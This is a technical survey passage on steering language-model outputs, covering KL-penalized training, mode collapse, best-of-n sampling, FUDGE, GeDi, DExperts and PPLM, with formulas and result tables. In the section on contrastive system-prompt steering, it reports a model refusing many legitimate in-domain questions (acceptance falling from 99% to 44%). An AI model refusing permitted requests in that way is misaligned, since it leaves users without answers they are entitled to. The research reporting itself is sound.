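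Other models of the same restricted kind came closer to exact conditioning, but the best mass-covering fit was valid only about 39% of the time, barely above the base model's 35%. It stayed varied largely because it failed to acquire the attribute. Real language models use the whole preceding text, so they are much less restricted than this toy model. Dymetman presents his argument as a qualitative prediction.

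The two accounts make different assumptions. GX-Chen and colleagues ask what a perfectly trained model would do, and call it diverse if all high-reward outputs are likely. Dymetman asks what an imperfect model would do, and judges it against the base model's own proportions. Together they make three predictions about lowering β:

| Reward | Can the model match the target? | Effect of lowering β |
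|---|---|---|
| Graded | Yes | Output concentrates on the highest scores |
| Yes-or-no | Yes | Output approaches exact conditioning |
| Yes-or-no | No | Output tends to concentrate on a few positive texts |

The test with 1 and 2 does not fit well into any of these rows. The rewards were equal, and a language model can easily represent any split between two answers, so the runs should have kept the base model's ratio. Unless that ratio was extremely lopsided, the shape of the target cannot explain why nearly every run settled on a single answer, and the runs that settled on 2 are the hardest to explain this way.

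The path that training takes is a likely explanation for the collapse. Without the memory restriction, Dymetman's toy model could represent exact conditioning, yet it still collapsed at small β. Starting from a model already trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a mechanism that could produce this. In a simplified model of reward training without a penalty, the ratio of two outputs' probabilities changes at the rate

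d/dt log (pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ,

where a is an output's advantage, its reward minus the current average. Two outputs with an advantage of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.10 and 0.01 get pushes of 0.05 and 0.005. The common output pulls ahead although the rewards are equal, simply because the model samples it more often.

A KL penalty pulls the model back toward the base-model ratio, and the penalized objective has a single optimum, which preserves this ratio when rewards are equal. Sinha and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that collapse is inevitable even with the penalty. But at small β the pull is weak, and training may end long before the pull has undone the early drift.

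Their remedy divides each reward by the output's frequency within the sampled group. It brought a model much closer to the intended distribution on a small grid task. But in a group of long texts, every output is usually unique, so the division would change all the rewards equally. The method needs outcomes that recur, such as final answers.

### Choosing a different divergence

Another response keeps exact conditioning as the target and changes how training measures the distance to it. The mode-seeking divergence KL(π‖p) is infinite if the model π ever writes a text that the target p excludes, so it can't be used with exact conditioning directly. The mass-covering divergence can. Kruszewski and colleagues use a family of divergences between the two, with a setting α that runs from mass-covering at 0 to mode-seeking at 1. Up to a constant factor, each output's reward becomes

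[p(y)/π(y)]^(1−α) − 1,

with a cap to keep rare outputs from causing huge updates. Near α = 1, every correct output gets almost the same reward. At lower values, outputs that the model neglects get more.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs that the proof assistant Lean could check, and tested it on 200 unseen problems. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. GRPO without a KL penalty did much better than the original model on the first attempt, but the original model had overtaken it by 16 attempts. On one problem, GRPO produced the same proof 16 times. Training with α = 0.25 gave the best pass@256 of any method and still beat the original model on the first attempt. With α = 0.999, the results resembled GRPO's.

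Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the divergence, not the target. Their comparison only partly supports this, because the GRPO model that lost so much diversity had no KL penalty. GRPO with a strong penalty (β = 0.1) kept much more of the original model's coverage, so the divergence's mode-seeking direction does not by itself force a severe collapse.

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) changed the penalty instead. They first identified prompts that the base model already answered correctly at least six or seven times out of eight. On those prompts, they trained the model to keep producing the base model's correct answers, using either a mass-covering penalty or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average. On harder prompts, they trained the model on reward with no penalty. The table shows the results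 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to write database queries.

| Training | Trained task: single answer | Trained task: pass@16 | Other databases: pass@16 | Mathematics: average pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Mode-seeking penalty | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Mass-covering penalty | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
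| Jensen–Shannon penalty | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

On the trained task, the direction of the penalty made almost no difference to pass@16. The new penalties preserved other abilities much better, particularly mathematics, which was not part of the training. That benefit may come from the rehearsal as much as from the divergence. The rehearsed answers are samples from the base model that passed a correctness check, so this part of the method is close to supervised fine-tuning on the output of exact conditioning. The rehearsal also explains how a mass-covering penalty can help here, although GX-Chen and colleagues found that reversing the usual penalty alone does not.

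The effect of the standard penalty also depended on the model. When Li, Zhou and colleagues trained a Qwen model on mathematics, average pass@k rose from 65.4% to 68.0% with the mode-seeking penalty and 70.7% with the Jensen–Shannon penalty. Rehearsing more prompts preserved more variety but limited what the model learned. When the Llama model rehearsed answers to every training prompt, its pass@16 on the trained task reached 76.6%, above the base model's. However, its single-answer accuracy fell to 57.4%, below that of plain GRPO.

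## Selecting and reweighting outputs while the model stays unchanged

Reward-based training needs a separate run for each attribute, but the same scorer can steer a model without training it. In best-of-n sampling, the base model writes n drafts for a prompt, the scorer rates them, and the program returns the highest-rated one.

### Keeping the best of n drafts

With a yes-or-no scorer and ties broken at random, best-of-n is exact conditioning with a limit on the number of attempts. If any draft is positive, the program returns a positive one, and the positive sentences keep their original proportions. Otherwise it returns negative text, which in the worked example happens 41% of the time with four drafts, 11% with ten and 1% with twenty.

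A graded scorer changes the outcome. Suppose a classifier gives the four positive sentences scores of 0.99, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and all negative text 0.02. The program returns a given output y with probability

F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ,

where F(y) is the share of the base model's output that scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the share that scores strictly lower. For the first sentence these are 1 and 0.9. With 50 drafts, it therefore makes up 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%, of the output. The yes-or-no scorer would have kept the effective number of outputs at 2.7.

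A short formula limits how far best-of-n can move from the base model. Rank each output by the share u of base-model output that scores below it. If ties never occur and every single output is rare, u is uniform between 0 and 1 for the base model, and the best of n drafts has density nuⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) under that density. The average of ln u is −1/n, which gives

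KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Many papers treated this formula as the exact divergence. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. In the paper's counterexample, there are two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as the number of drafts increases. In the worked example with a yes-or-no scorer, 100 drafts give a true divergence of 1.61 nats and a bound of 3.62.

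A small n can improve the output considerably while keeping it close to the base model's distribution. The best of n drafts beats a fresh draft from the base model with probability at most n/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 drafts is equally likely to be the best. With four drafts, the best can therefore win up to 80% of the time, with a KL divergence from the base model of no more than 0.64 nats.

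The method works poorly for rare attributes. The word "amazing" appeared in one in 435 of Kim and colleagues' texts, so conditioning exactly on it produces a distribution ln 435, or 6.08 nats, from the base model. Choosing the best of 100 drafts can move the distribution at most 3.62 nats, and the chosen draft contains the word only 21% of the time. The bound reaches 6.08 nats at about 1,180 drafts, and a 95% success rate takes about 1,300.

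Most of that work goes into finishing drafts that were never going to succeed. A program can instead choose among several continuations after each block of text. Beirami and colleagues report that this generally gives similar trade-offs with a tenth as many drafts, but the scorer then has to rate unfinished text.

### Reweighting one token at a time

The smallest possible block is a single token. Bayes's rule gives the next-token probabilities of the exactly conditioned model:

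p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎, a) = p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) · p(a | x₍≤ₜ₎) / p(a | x₍<ₜ₎).

Here x₍<ₜ₎ is the text so far and x₍≤ₜ₎ is the same text with the candidate token added. The denominator is the same for every candidate, so

p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎, a) ∝ p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) · p(a | x₍≤ₜ₎).

The base model supplies the first factor. The second is the probability that the *finished* text will have the attribute if the base model continues from this point. When we multiply the full formula over all the tokens in a text, each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving p(x)p(a|x)/p(a). With a perfect predictor of the second factor, we could therefore sample exactly from the conditional distribution in one draft.

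Three well-known methods estimate the second factor, or something like it, in different ways. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) trains a small classifier to predict the label of a whole text from its beginning, using every possible cutoff point in each labelled text. At each step, the program takes the base model's 200 most likely tokens and runs the classifier on the text with each one added. It then multiplies each token's probability by the classifier's probability and rescales the results. This requires up to 200 classifier scores per generated token, so the classifier has to be much smaller than the generator.

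Yang and Klein tested FUDGE on completing rhymed couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets. The second line had to be in iambic pentameter, rhyme with the first and end a sentence. They trained three predictors, one per requirement, on 10 million texts written by the base model. This is the right training data in principle, because the second factor concerns what the base model would write next. FUDGE met all three requirements in 44% of couplets, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and none for the base model. In one couplet, its choice of "pretty" put "clear" on the tenth syllable, where it rhymed with "fear".

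FUDGE's text was also slightly more varied than the fine-tuned model's (distinct-1 of 0.40 against 0.35) but less predictable (perplexity of 71 against 56). The distinct-1 score pools completions of 154 different lines, so it does not measure variety for a single prompt.

GeDi, the method of Krause and colleagues, uses a language model that has learned to write text for a given label. The program runs it twice, once with the positive label and once with the negative, and compares the results. With equally common labels,

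p(a | x₍≤ₜ₎) = P₊(x₍≤ₜ₎) / [P₊(x₍≤ₜ₎) + P₋(x₍≤ₜ₎)].

Two runs of the label-conditioned model, one for each label, score every token in the vocabulary, whereas a classifier must score each candidate token separately. To help the model tell the labels apart, Krause and colleagues trained it on a mix of next-token prediction loss and label classification loss. However, its label estimates describe texts in the labelled corpus, which may differ from the base model's own writing. For example, a review that opens with a complaint may end happily more often in the corpus than in text the base model generates.

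DExperts, which Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, introduced, skips the classification. It fine-tunes one small model, the expert, on text with the attribute, and another, the anti-expert, on text with the opposite attribute. The next-token probabilities are then

p̃(xₜ) ∝ p(xₜ) · [p₊(xₜ) / p₋(xₜ)]^α,

with all three models reading the same text so far. Suppose the base model gives "wonderful" and "dull" a probability of 0.02 each, the expert gives them 0.06 and 0.01, and the anti-expert gives them 0.01 and 0.06. At α = 1, "wonderful" becomes 36 times as likely as "dull". A word such as "film", which both small models use equally often, keeps its weight.

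DExperts limits its candidates to the tokens that make up the top 90% of the base model's probability. This keeps the small models from introducing words that are improbable under the base model, but it also means they can't promote an attribute whose vocabulary never enters that set.

On one graphics card, plain GPT-2 Large took 0.094 seconds to write 20 tokens. GeDi took 0.276 seconds, and DExperts took between 0.186 and 0.334 depending on the size of the added models. Liu and colleagues also had to fine-tune those models, which took about three minutes each for sentiment but more than 14 hours for the largest model of non-toxic comments.

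### Judging an unfinished text

None of the three has a perfect predictor, and scoring the text written so far, the obvious shortcut, works poorly. Suppose that the second positive sentence in the worked example opens with a complaint, as does half of the negative text. The complaint begins 46% of the base model's output, and 13% of the texts that begin with it turn out positive, compared with 26% for all other openings. Token-level control with these two probabilities begins 30% of its output with the complaint, which is exactly the right share.

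If a classifier that rates only the opening replaces the predictor, it gives the complaint 0.05, because it sounds negative, and the other openings 0.6. The complaint's share falls to about 7%. Even if control is perfect after the opening, the second sentence appears 7% of the time instead of 30%, and the effective number of outputs drops from 2.7 to 2.0. The attribute score would not show these changes, because every output would still be positive.

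Sequential Monte Carlo, a general statistical technique, can correct such early misjudgments. The program writes several drafts at once. At each checkpoint, it divides each draft's current score by its score at the previous checkpoint, then draws a new set of drafts with probabilities proportional to these ratios. Drafts with high ratios tend to be copied and those with low ratios tend to be dropped. Each copy then continues independently.

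Dividing the final score by the earlier one corrects for the first weighting. In the example, a draft that opens with the complaint gets a weight of 0.05 at the first checkpoint. If the finished draft is positive, its final score is 1, so its second weight is 1/0.05, or 20. A positive draft with another opening gets a first weight of 0.6 and a second weight of 1/0.6, or about 1.67. The two weights multiply to 1 in both cases, so with enough drafts the second sentence returns to 30% of the output.

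With few drafts, the correction often comes too late. If the program keeps four, then about 70% of the time the first round of copying leaves none that opens with the complaint, and later reweighting cannot bring one back. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own resampling method for image generators, which does not sample exactly from its target when the number of drafts is finite and the estimates are rough.

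Better early estimates reduce the loss. The ideal weight for an unfinished output is the final weight averaged over all the ways the base model might complete it. Gourabathina and colleagues approximate this by quickly generating a rough version of each finished image and scoring that preview. They generated eight images per prompt and tried to identify which would succeed after 10 of the 100 steps. A crude one-step prediction put 54% of the successes in the top half, barely better than chance, while an eight-step preview put 62% there. By step 80, both methods put 68% there. For text, the equivalent would be having a model finish each draft quickly and scoring the result.

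### What the strength exponent does

Developers often find that the attribute comes through too weakly, and they respond by raising the attribute factor to a power ω:

q(x) ∝ p(x) · p(a|x)^ω.

This has the same form as the optimum of KL-penalized training, with ln p(a|x) as the reward and β = 1/ω. The table shows the result of applying it to whole texts, with classifier scores of 0.99, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 for the positive sentences and 0.02 for negative text. As before, we assume that no two negative outputs are the same.

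| | ω = 1 | ω = 2 | ω = 5 | ω = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentence 1 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Positive sentence 2 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Positive sentence 3 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Positive sentence 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Share of output that is positive | 92% | 99.8% | ~100% | ~100% |
| Effective number of outputs | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| KL from the base model, in nats | 1.22 | 1.65 | 1.79 | 2.17 |

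Raising ω from 1 to 2 removes nearly all of the remaining negative text. Raising it from 2 to 5 barely increases the share of positive output but still reduces variety, because the exponent now mainly favors some positive sentences over others. At ω = 5, the reweighted distribution is further from the base model than exact conditioning, which is 1.61 nats away, and its effective number has fallen to 1.7. Output can therefore lose diversity even when the weights stay unchanged.

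Practice varies widely. Yang and Klein mention that FUDGE could use such a multiplier but leave it out because the result would no longer follow Bayes's rule. Liu and colleagues ran GeDi with its recommended exponent of 30. GeDi applies the exponent token by token and filters the candidates, so the last column of the table shows only the direction of the effect on its output.

The ratio in DExperts favors high-scoring texts more strongly than the attribute probability would. When the two labels are equally common, p₊/p₋ for a whole text is the odds of the attribute, p(a|x)/[1 − p(a|x)]. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.99 correspond to odds of 9 and 99. Weighting the four sentences by their odds would give the first one 94% of the output even with an exponent of 1. Liu and colleagues used α = 2 for toxicity and 3.2 for sentiment, although restricting the choice to the base model's likely tokens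 weakens the effect.

Stronger steering has a similar drawback in image generators. Gourabathina and colleagues generated four images at once from separate random starts, copying some and discarding others along the way. As they raised a fixed steering strength from 1 to 20, the average number of starts that led to any of the final four images fell from 2.59 to 1.06. The average score on three tests of how well the images matched their prompts rose only from 54.1 to 54.5. Choosing the strength separately for each prompt gave a score of 56.1 and kept an average of 1.95 starts. Images from the same start can still look different, so losing starts means fewer opportunities for variety, not necessarily images that look alike.

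### DExperts against models fine-tuned on non-toxic text

In 2021, Liu and colleagues compared how well DExperts and fine-tuning avoid toxic language, using GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) as the base model. Each method generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 10,000 harmless prompts, and a classifier checked them for toxicity.

One model was fine-tuned on the least toxic 2% of a web-text corpus. Another was fine-tuned on 1.4 million online comments that no annotator had marked as toxic, and DExperts also used this model as its expert.

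| Method | Toxic at least once in 25 | Perplexity | Distinct-2 | Distinct-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, no steering | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic web text | 36.0% | 31.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 46.4% | 40.6 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| DExperts, both models | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

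The model of non-toxic comments did little on its own, but using only its difference from a model of toxic comments worked very well. This is probably because most ordinary text is already harmless, so training on harmless text teaches a model little about what to avoid. Here it also taught the model to write like an online commenter, which may be why its perplexity rose. The contrast with toxic comments largely cancels that style, as GeDi's contrast did with film vocabulary.

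The diversity scores are less informative. Every method except the version of DExperts without an expert scored within about 0.02 of the base model, including both fine-tuned models. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that fine-tuning narrowed the output. But distinct-n over 25 short continuations measures only variety in wording, and Liu and colleagues did not measure copying.

Human readers broadly confirmed the main result. In comparisons with each alternative, they rated DExperts less toxic more often than more toxic, and they rated it as fluent as unsteered GPT-2. About 650 toxic comments and a matching amount of harmless text were enough for DExperts to reduce toxicity to roughly GeDi's level. It also worked on GPT-3 Ada, which Liu and colleagues could access only through a service that returned the 100 most likely tokens at each step. On that model, DExperts cut the share of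 prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 51.5% to 11.1%.

Fine-tuning beat DExperts in one of the sentiment comparisons. On prompts that nearly always led the base model to negative text, a model fine-tuned on positive film reviews produced positive continuations 44% of the time, compared with 36% for DExperts. It did this by turning almost everything toward films, and it had a higher perplexity (64, compared with 46). On neutral prompts, DExperts produced positive continuations 94% of the time, compared with 80% for the fine-tuned model.

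### Newer methods

More recent work moves the steering away from individual tokens, or does without the extra models. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop-Think-AutoRegress*, built a model called STAR-LDM that plans before it writes. Starting from random noise, it refines a list of 768 numbers that represents the meaning of the coming passage, then writes text to fit. A small classifier steers the plan while it is still taking shape. At each refinement step, the program follows

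∇ log p(z) + s · ∇ log p(a|z),

where z is the unfinished plan and ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. The guidance scale s plays the same role as the exponent ω.

STAR-LDM produced more distinct three-word sequences than DExperts at comparable levels of control, based on ten continuations for each of 1,000 neutral prompts. At s = 5, it cut toxicity sharply while its diversity stayed close to the base model's. At s = 2, it scored above 0.95 for positive sentiment with little loss of fluency.

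These curves leave the main question open because the steering acts on meaning, but the diversity score counts word sequences. Those can stay varied while the content narrows, as in the Think model's stories. All the models also wrote with a penalty on repeated words, which helps keep this kind of score high. The steering needs no training beyond the small classifier, but Lovelace and colleagues first had to train GPT-2 Large with its new planning parts on 16 billion tokens.

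Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, need no classifier or second model. They run one model under two system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives an assistant. One describes the desired character, and the other is a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". They then exaggerate the difference between the two sets of logits:

z = z_character + α(z_character − z_default).

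The second run roughly doubles the computation. The method can change behavior that a plain prompt can't. When told to play a weak student, Qwen-2.5-14B still solved 91% of its mathematics problems, but with the method at α = 2 it solved 11%. Its accuracy when playing a strong student also fell, from 92.5% to 75.5%.

Another test told models to answer only questions in one field, such as medicine. At α = 2, Llama-3.1-8B refused 81% of ordinary off-topic questions, up from 18%, but it accepted only 44% of legitimate ones, down from 99%. Dong and colleagues describe acceptance as stable in one passage, but it fell in all five models they tested. Replacing the default prompt with one that describes the unwanted behaviour mostly restored acceptance. Llama then accepted 97% of legitimate questions and refused 55% of off-topic ones, but it refused under 4% of disguised off-topic questions.

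Dong and colleagues ran every test at a temperature of 0, where a model gives the same answer each time, so we can't judge diversity from their results. Their method may reduce it, because their formula has the same form as DExperts without an expert, the version that lost the most variety in the toxicity test, with distinct-3 falling from 0.85 to 0.73.

*Weightless Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) goes further and tries to reproduce the effect of supervised fine-tuning. The method starts with a sample of an author's writing. At each position, it measures the gap between the token the author used and the probabilities the model gave, which is the error that fine-tuning would correct. It then estimates how correcting these errors would change the logits for the current prompt, and adds that change to the logits.

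To make this estimate, the program runs the model ten times with different parts of the network randomly switched off. If the logits at a point in the author's text and the logits for the prompt tend to move together across these runs, a correction at that point should carry over to the prompt. Leaving out this step lowered the average score from 0.335 to 0.277.

The tests involved writing paper titles, news headlines and paraphrased tweets in the style of particular authors, and measured word overlap with what those authors had written. With Qwen3-8B, the method averaged 0.335, compared with 0.321 for fine-tuning. With Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 0.287, compared with 0.259. On paper titles, it roughly matched fine-tuning with less than 7% of the computation. Two annotators preferred its style in 31 of 50 comparisons with fine-tuning, a margin small enough to be due to chance.

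Zhang and colleagues did not measure diversity or copying, and a method that successfully imitates fine-tuning may well have the same problems with both. In one case study, they compared how a single step of each method changed the logits. For the ten tokens that their method raised most, the similarity between the changes was 0.875, where 1 means the same direction. Many of the tokens that rose most were words from the author's earlier posts.

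## Steering by gradients at each token in Plug and Play Language Models

Fine-tuning has to be repeated for each new attribute. Dathathri and colleagues introduced Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM) in 2019 to avoid this. PPLM keeps the weights of a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 frozen and changes the model's activations as it generates text. A separate attribute model supplies the direction of the change, and it can be 100,000 times smaller than the language model (Uber, *Controlling Text Generation with Plug and Play Language Models*, 2019).

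### One token, step by step

At each layer, a transformer such as GPT-2 stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token. To predict the next token, each layer compares the current position with the stored keys, and the more closely a key matches, the more of its value the layer uses. Earlier tokens affect the prediction only through these keys and values, so PPLM changes only these.

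To write one token, the program goes through five steps:

1. It runs the model forward to get the next-token probabilities.
2. It computes the attribute score, log p(a|x).
3. It works backward through the network to find the gradient of the score, and shifts the stored keys and values slightly in the direction that raises the score fastest. It carries out steps 1 to 3 three times with a word list and ten times with a classifier.
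4. It runs the model forward again with the changed keys and values.
5. It draws a token from the ten most likely candidates.

If H stands for the stored keys and values and ΔH for the total change to them, which starts at zero, each repetition of step 3 makes the update

ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ, where g = ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH).

The step size α is the main control on steering strength. The method also divides the gradient by ‖g‖^γ, its length raised to the power γ, to control how much a steep gradient enlarges the step. With γ = 1, the setting for sentiment, every step has the same length.

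The simplest attribute model is a list of words on a topic, such as "experiment", "gravity" and "laws" for science. The attribute model's score is the logarithm of the probability that the next token is on the list. Because PPLM changes activations instead of directly raising the probabilities of listed words, it can also promote related words. In one science sample, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before any word from the list.

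For sentiment, Dathathri and colleagues trained a one-layer classifier on labelled film reviews. It has about a thousand weights per attribute, and its input is the average of GPT-2's final-layer activations over the text. The score must also reflect the next token, but a gradient can't pass through a random draw. The program therefore feeds GPT-2 an average of the embeddings of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The score covers only the text so far and this averaged token, so it has the weakness of any method that scores unfinished text.

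### Keeping the text readable

Following the attribute gradient alone soon ruins the text. A classifier trained on real sentences can give high scores to activations that no ordinary text would produce, and the gradient leads toward them. The word-list score is highest when the next word is certain to come from the list, whether or not the sentence makes sense.

PPLM therefore ties the output to the base model in two ways. One is a penalty on the KL divergence between the modified and original next-token distributions, with a weight of 0.01, which the program includes when it computes the gradient. The other is a geometric mix of the two distributions, from which it draws the token:

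p_mix(x) ∝ p̃(x)^w · p(x)^(1−w).

Here p̃ is the modified distribution, p is the original, and w is between 0.8 and 0.95. Suppose the base model gives "experiment" a probability of 0.001 and the updates raise it to 0.5, leaving all other words in their original proportions. Mixing lowers the probability to 0.33 with w = 0.9 and to 0.20 with w = 0.8.

These ties are fairly weak. Suppose the listed words have a total probability of 1%. Making the next word certain to come from the list raises the attribute score by ln 100, or 4.6. This requires a KL divergence of at least 4.6 nats, but a weight of 0.01 reduces that minimum penalty to 0.046. If the updates continued until the objective stopped improving, the penalty would not stop the model from writing almost only listed words. PPLM must therefore rely heavily on taking only a few small steps to stay close to the original model.

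Samples at different step sizes fit this explanation. Dathathri and colleagues steered continuations of "The potato" toward science and varied only the step size. At 0.01, their usual setting for topics, the text discussed research on potatoes and health. At 0.1, it repeated "experiment" until the end. Uber notes that some samples repeat keywords at only three times the usual step size.

For topics, PPLM updates only the keys and values of the last five tokens, and it makes smaller updates when a word on the topic's list is unlikely to fit. Stopping the updates after the first 20 tokens also reduced repetition. The main experiments always used both constraints that keep PPLM close to the base model, so they do not show how much each contributes.

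### Results for topics

PPLM also selects among finished samples. It generates ten, discards those with low distinct-n scores and ranks the rest by the attribute model's score, keeping the best three for topics and the best one for sentiment. To separate the effects of steering and ranking, Dathathri and colleagues tested GPT-2 with neither, with each alone and with both.

The topic experiment used seven word lists and 20 openings such as "The issue focused". Each version generated three samples for each combination, for a total of 420. Human annotators compared pairs of samples for relevance to the topic, with the options "both" and "neither", and rated fluency from 1 to 5.

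| Method | On topic | Perplexity | Distinct-3 | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11.1% | 39.9 | 0.93 | 3.60 |
| GPT-2 with ranking | 15.8% | 38.4 | 0.94 | 3.68 |
| PPLM without ranking | 46.9% | 43.6 | 0.92 | 3.39 |
| PPLM with ranking | 51.7% | 44.0 | 0.94 | 3.52 |
| CTRL | 50.0% | 24.5 | 0.93 | 3.63 |
| Weighted decoding | 35.7% | 32.1 | 0.89 | 3.48 |

Steering accounts for most of the gain, and ranking adds about five points whether or not the model is steered. With both, the share of text on topic ranged from 27% for military subjects to 69% for politics. The distinct-3 scores hardly changed, but for the ranked versions this is partly because the program had discarded repetitive samples. The score also pools continuations of 20 openings, so it is a poor measure of variety among continuations of any one opening.

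CTRL is a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with about 50 control codes, which are labels placed at the start of a text. Its codes covered only five of the seven topics. On those five, 56.0% of PPLM's samples were on topic, compared with 50.0% of CTRL's. CTRL's text was more predictable, probably because its near-greedy sampling favours the most likely tokens.

Weighted decoding multiplied the probability of every listed word by 11 and did not change the activations. In a direct comparison, its text was on topic 35.7% of the time, compared with 47.8% for PPLM. The table's perplexity for weighted decoding may be a mistake, since its perplexities for the seven separate topics average about 42.

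### Results for sentiment

For sentiment, each version generated 45 positive and 45 negative samples from 15 openings such as "The chicken" and "The lake". The classifier in the table is separate from the one that steered PPLM and was trained on a different set of film reviews.

| Method | Correct: human raters | Correct: classifier | Perplexity | Distinct-3 | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 19.3% | 52.2% | 42.1 | 0.86 | 3.54 |
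| GPT-2 with ranking | 41.5% | 62.2% | 44.6 | 0.87 | 3.65 |
| PPLM without ranking | 39.6% | 64.4% | 41.8 | 0.86 | 2.79 |
| PPLM with ranking | 73.7% | 78.8% | 46.6 | 0.91 | 3.29 |
| CTRL | 76.7% | 96.6% | 37.4 | 0.89 | 3.54 |
| Weighted decoding | 18.9% | 52.2% | 31.7 | 0.83 | 3.67 |
| GPT-2 tuned by reward | 13.3% | 77.8% | 217.3 | 0.94 | 3.31 |

For sentiment, picking the best of ten ordinary GPT-2 samples worked slightly better than gradient steering alone and produced far more fluent text. GPT-2 writes positive or negative text often enough that ten samples include some good candidates, but it writes about any particular topic less often. Choosing from ten samples instead of three also makes the selection stricter.

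Without ranking, PPLM's steering substantially reduced fluency, from 3.54 to 2.79, although perplexity stayed almost the same. Ranking recovered much of the lost fluency, perhaps because it came with the repetition filter. Most of the rise from 19.3% to 73.7% depended on generating ten samples for each one kept.

Weighted decoding, which multiplies each token's probability by the classifier's probability for the text so far, was no better than plain GPT-2 at producing the target sentiment. CTRL did slightly better than PPLM in a direct comparison, 76.7% against 70.0%, but CTRL had learned sentiment from rated product reviews, so it needed a labelled corpus and far more training.

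### The fine-tuned baseline

The last row of the table is the only fine-tuned GPT-2 in the comparison. Its human-rated accuracy is only 13.3%, but that figure may be too low. Dathathri and colleagues report exactly twice as much, 26.7%, for the same model in their breakdown by sentiment. They tested it only on positive text, so the 13.3% may be an average that counts the missing negative half as zero. Even 26.7% is far below the classifier's 77.8%, which suggests that much of the text the classifier accepted as positive did not seem positive to people.

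This model learned from a reward based on human judgments of positivity, not from a corpus of positive text. It also had higher distinct-n scores than PPLM. In a like-for-like comparison on positive text alone, its distinct-1 score was 0.54 and PPLM's was 0.39. Its perplexity was 217, so the higher scores probably reflect odd text more than a useful range of ideas. Dathathri and colleagues did not measure copying. Their experiment gives a reason to distrust this particular reward-tuned model, but no evidence that fine-tuning on labelled text makes a model copy its corpus or narrows its output.

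### Training adapters on PPLM's output

Some of the same researchers soon returned to fine-tuning to make PPLM fast enough for conversation. In *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models*, Madotto, Ishii and colleagues (2020) used PPLM to steer DialoGPT, a model trained on Reddit conversations, toward six attributes: positive, negative, question, business, sport, and science and technology. They then trained an adapter for each attribute on the responses PPLM had produced. Each adapter adds less than 1.5% to the number of parameters.

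The experiment used 1,100 openings from 100 conversations, with 80% for creating training responses and the rest for testing. For every method, the program generated ten responses and kept the one the attribute classifier scored highest.

| | DialoGPT | PPLM | Adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 39.6 | 45.9 | 41.6 |
| Distinct-1 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Distinct-2 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Distinct-3 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
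| Seconds per token | | 148.5 | 0.123 |

The adapters' output showed the attributes more strongly than the text they had learned from. On the classifiers that steered PPLM, the adapters scored 97% and PPLM scored 73%. On separately trained classifiers, the adapters scored 70% and PPLM 50%. The individual scores for five of the attributes average 83% and 65%, which does not match those overall figures, but the adapters lead on all five. Selection probably contributed to the gain, because the program kept the best of ten responses both when creating the training text and when testing the adapters. Training also reinforces what the responses have in common, which is mainly the attribute.

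Human annotators agreed that the adapters followed the attributes best, with PPLM second. The methods did not differ significantly in how human their responses seemed to them. The test may favour the adapters somewhat, because the openings overlap and were split at random, so parts of the same conversations appear in both the training and test sets.

The drawback was a narrower vocabulary. Negative responses often used "horrible", "terrible" or "worst", and positive ones "beautiful", "happy" or "wonderful". This is better evidence of narrowing from fine-tuning than the reward-tuned GPT-2 provides, because the adapters imitated a labelled corpus, although a steered model wrote that corpus. But Madotto and colleagues did not measure copying, and the distinct-n scores pool responses to different openings, so the adapters may have reused the same adjectives while giving varied answers to any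 one prompt.

### Speed and reliability

PPLM needs several forward and backward passes through the whole model for every token. In tests by Krause and colleagues with a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, PPLM took 3.1 seconds per token, compared with 0.06 for the plain model and 0.095 for GeDi. *Diffusion Guided Language Modeling* (2024) reports that PPLM takes 270 times as long to run as GPT-2.

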